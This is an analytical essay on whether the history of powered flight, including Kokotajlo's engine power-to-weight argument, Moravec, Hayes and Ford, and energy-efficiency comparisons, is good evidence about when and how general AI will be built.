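Kokotajlo thinks that engines determined when the aeroplane was invented. In an essay on birds and planes published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he says he guessed, before he had any data, that aeroplanes would have appeared soon after engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. He then found that the Wrights' engine had come close. According to figures that his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected for other engines, the first flights came at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

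Kokotajlo acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures are for whole locomotives, so they make the engines look worse than they were, perhaps by half. The muscle figure comes from a single species of bird, though Kokotajlo thinks doubling or halving it would change little.

Figures from Chanute's introduction to Wilbur Wright's lecture support him on the decade. Chanute said in 1901 that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that some now weighed only 10. At 60 pounds per horsepower, the Flyer's 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as the whole aircraft with its pilot. Nobody could have flown with an engine that heavy, however well they understood control.

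Control could also have come much earlier. Gliders need no engine, and Cayley was flying unmanned ones in the 1800s, so somebody could have learned to balance a larger one at almost any time in the century. Few people tried, and Chanute said that engineers had stayed away because they saw no prospect of a light enough motor. Once such a motor existed, the Wrights took only six years to go from a kite to an aeroplane that could turn safely.

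In that decade, though, control was the obstacle. Maxim's machine had enough power to lift itself in 1894, and Langley's engine produced several times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that balance and steering were the only important problem left. The next two years showed that he was largely right, although he had underestimated the difficulty of designing the wings and propellers.

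The data are also too coarse to show that bird muscle marks a special threshold. On Chanute's figures, engine weight for a given power halved about every six years, so doubling or halving the threshold would move the predicted date by only six years. The prediction would still look successful on a graph that covers a century or more. By the same measure, the Wrights' better propellers were worth two to three years of engine progress.

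Kokotajlo also claims that with engines a hundred times more powerful, people could have flown with very crude designs. This is plausible for wings and propellers, since extra power makes up for waste, but less convincing for balance. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later withdrew it because a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a machine. Some early experimenters had made a similar mistake. Wright and Wright recalled that these experimenters hung the weight far below the wings, and that their machines swung like pendulums. Small drones today have simple rotors and plenty of power, but they stay level because a computer adjusts the speed of each rotor many times a second.

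## How far does the comparison with flight hold for intelligence?

The Wright brothers flew without knowing how a bird flaps its wings. Writers on AI have compared their field with flight since at least the 1970s. Some use the comparison to argue that computing power matters more than theory, and others use it to argue that researchers should stop imitating people.

### Moravec's shingle

In his 1976 essay, Moravec wrote that flying with too weak an engine was "heartbreakingly difficult", but that with enough power even a roof shingle would fly. He thought the best time to refine the aerodynamics was after somebody had a mediocre aeroplane to experiment with. He saw AI researchers as having too weak an engine. They knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems, but their computers were far too slow to run them, so they spent their time looking for solutions that needed less computation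 and might not exist.

Moravec's example of an underpowered machine, Langley's steam aircraft, is a poor choice. Langley's steam models flew, and his full-sized Aerodrome failed even though it had over four times the power-to-weight ratio of the Wright Flyer. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected to the other half of the comparison. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, he called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

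Moravec thought computers needed to be up to a million times faster, and that engineers could do this in ten years. By 1997 the fastest supercomputer was over a million times as fast as the PDP-10 he had used, but still no program could see as well as a person, which supports McCarthy. However, few AI researchers could use such a machine. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 ran on two graphics chips roughly as fast as the 1997 supercomputer, and most of its methods dated from the 1980s. Some old ideas did work much better with more computing power, but much later than Moravec expected.

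### Fooling the pigeons

A machine passes the Turing test if a judge who exchanges messages with it and with a person can't reliably tell which is which. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford imagined the same test for aircraft. A machine would have to fly so much like a bird that observers couldn't tell the difference, and no aircraft would pass. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a well-known joking version, in which aeronautical engineers try to fool pigeons. Ford and Hayes developed the comparison further in *Scientific American* in 1998.

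They thought that copying birds had made sense at first, because nobody knew which features mattered. Even the beak might have kept a bird stable, so inventors copied as much as they could. In their account, progress came when inventors stopped copying and pursued separate goals, such as lift and balance. They added that nobody discovered the airfoil (the cross-section that gives a wing its lift) in nature, because real bird wings are too complicated to suggest it. That goes too far, because Lilienthal studied storks before he measured curved wings. Birds gave him a useful idea, which he then tested on surfaces without feathers.

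Hayes and Ford compared psychology with the study of birds, AI with aeronautical engineering, and computer science with aerodynamics, the theory that covers both birds and aircraft. In the abstract of a talk, Ford (2019) made the stronger claim that the laws of thought apply to any reasoner, human or machine, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. According to Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines*, his position was controversial among AI researchers.

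The comparison is limited because nobody has written down laws of thought comparable to the laws of aerodynamics. Even in flight, a theory that works for machines may not transfer to animals. National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* explains that the rules for fixed wings fail when biologists apply them to birds. The physics is the same, but the engineers' simplifications leave out flapping. A good theory of artificial networks might likewise explain little about brains, though people could still build the networks.

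### Kokotajlo's argument about complexity

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo answers people who infer from the brain's complexity that AI must be difficult. He invents a debate between Shorty, who expects transformative AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't, and compares it with the same debate about flying machines in the late 1800s. The modern Longs says that brains don't seem to learn by backpropagation, that cells other than neurons may matter, and that brains can adapt to damage. The earlier Longs says that machines don't flap, that tiny eddies around the feathers may matter, and that birds can regrow feathers, but aeroplanes turned out not to need flapping, feather eddies or regrowth.

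Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo thinks our brains would look just as they do now, for several reasons:

- A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder. A small brain with clever refinements suits an animal better.
- A longer childhood would provide more experience but also more chances to die before reproducing, so evolution builds in instincts instead.
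- Evolution tests millions of animals over millions of generations anyway, so it gets refinements almost free.
- An animal that learned everything from scratch might be very capable and have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to give animals the right goals.

The argument is easier to judge as a calculation. When someone learns that the brain is complex, the odds that AI needs a complex design change as follows:

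new odds = old odds × P(complex brain | AI needs a complex design) / P(complex brain | a simple design would do)

If evolution is almost certain to produce complex brains whether or not a simple design for intelligence exists, the complexity of brains hardly changes the odds that one exists. Even if evolution had a one in five chance of finding a simple design where one existed, the odds against there being one would rise only by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

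The comparison with flight is a good answer to anyone whose only argument is the brain's complexity. But it doesn't change the odds of building general AI, so someone with other reasons to think AI difficult should still think so.

### Data efficiency as a test case

Kokotajlo accepts that AI's lack of some property of the brain could be a valid objection. But the objector has to show both that transformative AI needs the property and that people won't obtain it soon after they can train networks as large as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. An objection to aircraft based on soaring would have failed this test because aeroplanes don't need to soar. An objection based on control would also have failed because, although aeroplanes need control, the Wrights achieved it within a few years.

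His example is data efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. An objection is bad if it rests only on the fact that AI needs far more data than people do and that a person who learned so slowly would be severely disabled. The same reasoning would count against aeroplanes, which work even though a bird that used energy the way they do would probably die quickly.

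To strengthen the objection, he first argues that transformative AI would need this property. It would have to do things like run companies, lead armies and design chips. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes at such work, and by the time it had enough experience, the world would have changed and its skills would be out of date.

He then argues that the property is hard to obtain. Researchers have tried for decades to make AI learn from less data. Larger networks learn more from each example, but if the existing trend holds, networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still learn less from each example than people do. A computer could search for better learning methods, but evolution's search took so long that a few orders of magnitude more computation might not be enough.

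Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He had not checked its claims, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that somebody in 1895 could have made equally plausible but wrong arguments about energy efficiency and flight control.

For general AI, the claim of necessity is stronger than he allows. People can learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks, so a system that couldn't do this would not match them in nearly all domains. But a system that could do this might still have needed enormous amounts of data in its original training, as language models do. The objection has to show that systems trained on that much data can't later learn new things quickly, and that researchers won't soon find a way to change this.

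### Allen and Greaves's bird

Allen and Greaves used bird flight to argue for more understanding of the brain. They said that a diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know "how everything functions together" (quoted in Big Think).

Allen and Greaves are right about simulation, since a diagram of a bird shows where a feather is but not how far it bends in a gust. But the Wrights never simulated a bird. Allen and Greaves describe three ways to get the software. The bird example is about duplication, while an aeroplane is more like something created from scratch.

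Part of their point does apply to the Wrights, who had to learn how the parts of their own machine worked together. For instance, warping the wings created drag that turned the glider the wrong way. The Wrights learned this by flying gliders, not by studying birds, which is a reason to expect that AI builders will need to experiment on AI.

### Knowing when it works

Flight has a fairly clear test of success. Orville Wright's standard was that a machine carrying a man had to rise under its own power, fly forward without losing speed and land at a point as high as where it started. People still argued despite this standard, and the Smithsonian displayed Langley's Aerodrome for years as the first machine capable of carrying a man in flight, withdrawing the claim only in 1942.

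Intelligence has no agreed test. Hayes and Ford complained that the Turing test can't measure progress, because it detects only complete success, and that the result depends on how clever the judge is. In one competition, some judges decided that a woman was a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs of information.

Their remedy was to test particular abilities, as the Wrights had worked separately on lift, power and balance. That works well for translation or chess but less well for general AI, because nobody can write a list that covers nearly all the domains of human thought, and developers can train a system for whatever is on the list.

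The lack of a test for general intelligence may matter less once a generally intelligent system exists. Many people doubted the Wrights, but most of them stopped after Wilbur flew in public in France in 1908. A system that could take over almost any office job and learn it as quickly as a new employee would probably settle most of the argument in the same way. The lack of a test does more harm earlier, when developers need to know whether a change has made their system more intelligent or only better at existing benchmarks.

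### Energy and the parts of flight

Aeroplanes also do only part of what birds do. Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. AI Impacts compared flying animals and machines on energy, partly to learn what to expect when engineers compete with evolution on intelligence. These are some of the average figures from the current version, AI Impacts (2020), which the group updated in 2022:

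| | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per unit of energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The right-hand column mostly reflects size, since a butterfly weighs about half a gram and a 747 some 300 tonnes. The middle column adjusts for weight. On that measure, the original 2020 version of AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* put the albatross two to eight times ahead of the best machine, and the blog post *flights of wonder* said that evolution had "mostly won". In 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr, an unmanned solar-powered aircraft, and concluded that engineers had beaten evolution by two orders of magnitude.

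That conclusion comes from a mistake in the accounting. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) takes the 56,000 kilometres that the aircraft flew in 26 days and divides them by the energy in its batteries, which is

24 kg × 435 watt-hours per kg = 10,440 watt-hours, or about 37,600 kilojoules

The Zephyr's score of 111.7 counts only one battery charge, but the sun recharged the batteries every day. If the Zephyr used a full charge each night and the same amount of energy each day, it used 52 times as much energy as one charge holds. Its score then falls to 2.1, about the same as the albatross's.

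A simple formula confirms that something was wrong. In steady, level flight, lift equals weight and the engine has to overcome only the drag, so

mass × distance / energy = efficiency × (lift / drag) / *g*

Here efficiency is the share of the energy that does useful work against drag, and *g* is the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A 747 has an efficiency of about a third and a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17, which gives 0.58, close to AI Impacts' 0.61. The Zephyr would need a lift-to-drag ratio of over 1,000 to score 111.7 without outside help, and the best gliders reach about 70. The albatross also had help, from the wind, which AI Impacts didn't count. If its muscles turn a quarter of their energy into useful work, it would need a ratio of 86 to reach its score without the wind, several times what any bird has.

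Evolution therefore has no clear lead over modern aircraft at carrying weight once outside energy is counted. The Wright Flyer's score is more relevant to AI. It was about 50 times worse than an albatross's and five times worse than a butterfly's, yet the plane flew. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a machine can be far less efficient than an animal and still do the job.

The missing abilities are a more serious problem for the comparison. An aeroplane counts as a success if it carries people through the air, even if it can't perch, hover or catch fish. General AI, by definition, has to match people in nearly all domains, which is more like requiring a machine to do almost everything a bird does in the air. Kokotajlo can reply that he is writing about transformative AI, which only has to be capable enough to change the world, and that powerful research tools might do that. Hayes and Ford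 didn't want a replica of human abilities. Flight is therefore better evidence that people can build very useful AI without copying the brain than that they can build general AI that way.

### Lift, drag and their missing counterparts

The formula above applies to both a butterfly and a jumbo jet. David MacKay's *Planes II* likewise compares the energy a 747, a godwit and an Arctic tern use per tonne per kilometre. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced a third of the expected lift, they could use such quantities to find which numbers were wrong. If an AI system fails at a month-long project, nobody can calculate what it lacked.

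A language model's error at predicting text falls smoothly as its size, data and training computation grow, and developers can forecast a large model's error from those of small ones. But they have no formula for predicting from that error whether a model could run a laboratory or a company. The Wrights would have been in a similar position if they could predict an engine's power but didn't know how much power an airplane needed to fly.

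Kokotajlo proposes size and training time as the key variables for AI, in place of an engine's power and weight. He admits that he didn't argue for this choice and that he left both terms vague. The vagueness matters a lot, because estimates of the brain's speed run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so over 32 years (10^9 seconds) a brain performs between 10^21 and 7 × 10^30 FLOP. GPT-3's training in 2020 used about 300 times the lower figure, while the higher figure is 14,000 times what Grok 4's training used. A factor-of-two uncertainty in the engine threshold moves the predicted date of flight by six years, whereas the two ends of the range for AI are about 16 years apart, even with training computation growing fourfold a year.

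### Other inventions with a living model

People may remember flight because it succeeded, and writers are likely to choose encouraging comparisons over inventions that never arrived. Kokotajlo himself considered flight weak evidence. He wanted somebody to study other attempts to design something that already existed in nature, and thought that if flight proved typical, this would be strong evidence that transformative AI is near.

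Making fertiliser is much like flight, in that engineers matched a natural process by a different method. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. In the early 1900s Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch did the same at around 500 °C and about 200 atmospheres, after Bosch's company had tested some 2,500 catalysts. Nobody worked out the structure of the bacterial enzyme until 1992. Similarly, according to the University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird*, designers of robot arms had to unlearn what they knew about their own arms, because a machine's joints needn't have the limits of an elbow.

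Close imitation can also be slower than starting from scratch. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* argues that the example of birds repeatedly held back aircraft design. AVweb's *DeLaurier's Path To Enlightenment* recounts the 30 years James DeLaurier spent on a full-sized aircraft with flapping wings. He had ideas for it in the 1970s and a complete machine in 1996. In 2006, it flew for 14 seconds with help from a small jet engine.

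Other cases are less encouraging. Solar panels capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but artificial photosynthesis, which would turn sunlight directly into fuel, is still a research project after decades of work. Chemists can make penicillin from simple ingredients, but factories still grow the mould because it is cheaper. Albatrosses cross oceans by dynamic soaring, which takes energy from differences in wind speed. The *perpetual flight programme thesis* from ARIA, a British research agency, describes birds as having perfected the technique. Hobbyists use it to fly model gliders at over 500 miles an hour, but no aircraft routinely crosses an ocean that way.

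Engineers sometimes return to biology after they have a working machine. The 2025 review *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* covers features that aircraft could still borrow, including tiny grooves on feathers that reduce drag. In 2021, Stanford researchers gave a drone legs modelled on a falcon's, and it could land on branches. Hayes and Ford had thought aircraft would probably never do this.

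These examples are not a random sample either. In them, engineers managed without biology mostly when they wanted one result and could apply far more power or heat than an organism can. They did worse when the result depended on many small parts working together under tight limits. General AI could fall into either group, because its builders can use far more electricity than a brain does but want many abilities from one system.

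### Why flight gives little support to simulated evolution

This history gives little support to the idea of evolving general AI in a computer. Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that evolution made flapping animals, but engineers who wanted a flapping machine studied animals and aerodynamics, used whatever tools they had, and tested their ideas. They didn't run a search through generations of body plans and reward the ones that flew best. He says the same of robots and artificial photosynthesis, where he knew of no evolutionary search except for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in one spot of a design people had already chosen.

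Flight therefore fits the argument from problem difficulty, in which engineers reach evolution's results by their own methods, much better than the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It also fits large training runs better than it fits evolutionary algorithms. Kokotajlo distinguishes using computation to search for a design from using it to make the design problem easier. He argues that more designs work when there is power to spare, so people find one sooner. The aeroplane is an example, and its inventors didn't need an evolutionary search to find it. He doesn't claim that enlarging a bad design makes it work, and says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with a hundred times the power.

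Byrnes's examples are weaker evidence about the future than they look. The Wrights had to build every glider by hand and might die testing it, so they could not search through millions of candidates. A computer can test millions of programs safely, and engineers have used evolutionary search where trials take little effort. In 1964 Ingo Rechenberg, then a student in Berlin, put a plate with five hinges in a wind tunnel and bent it at random. Each hinge had 51 positions, so the plate could take 51^5, or 345 million, shapes. He kept the changes that reduced drag, and after about 300 trials the plate was nearly flat. Evolution strategies grew out of this work. But Rechenberg was improving a single shape and had an exact measure of success, and aeroplanes had already been flying for 60 years.

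Chemists wanted enzymes that would work in organic solvents, but they couldn't design them because nobody could predict which changes to an enzyme would help. In 1993 Frances Arnold and Keqin Chen reported that rounds of random mutation and selection had produced a version of one enzyme, subtilisin, that was 256 times as active in a solvent as the original. Ten of its 275 amino acids had changed, and the other 265 were the ones that bacteria had already evolved.
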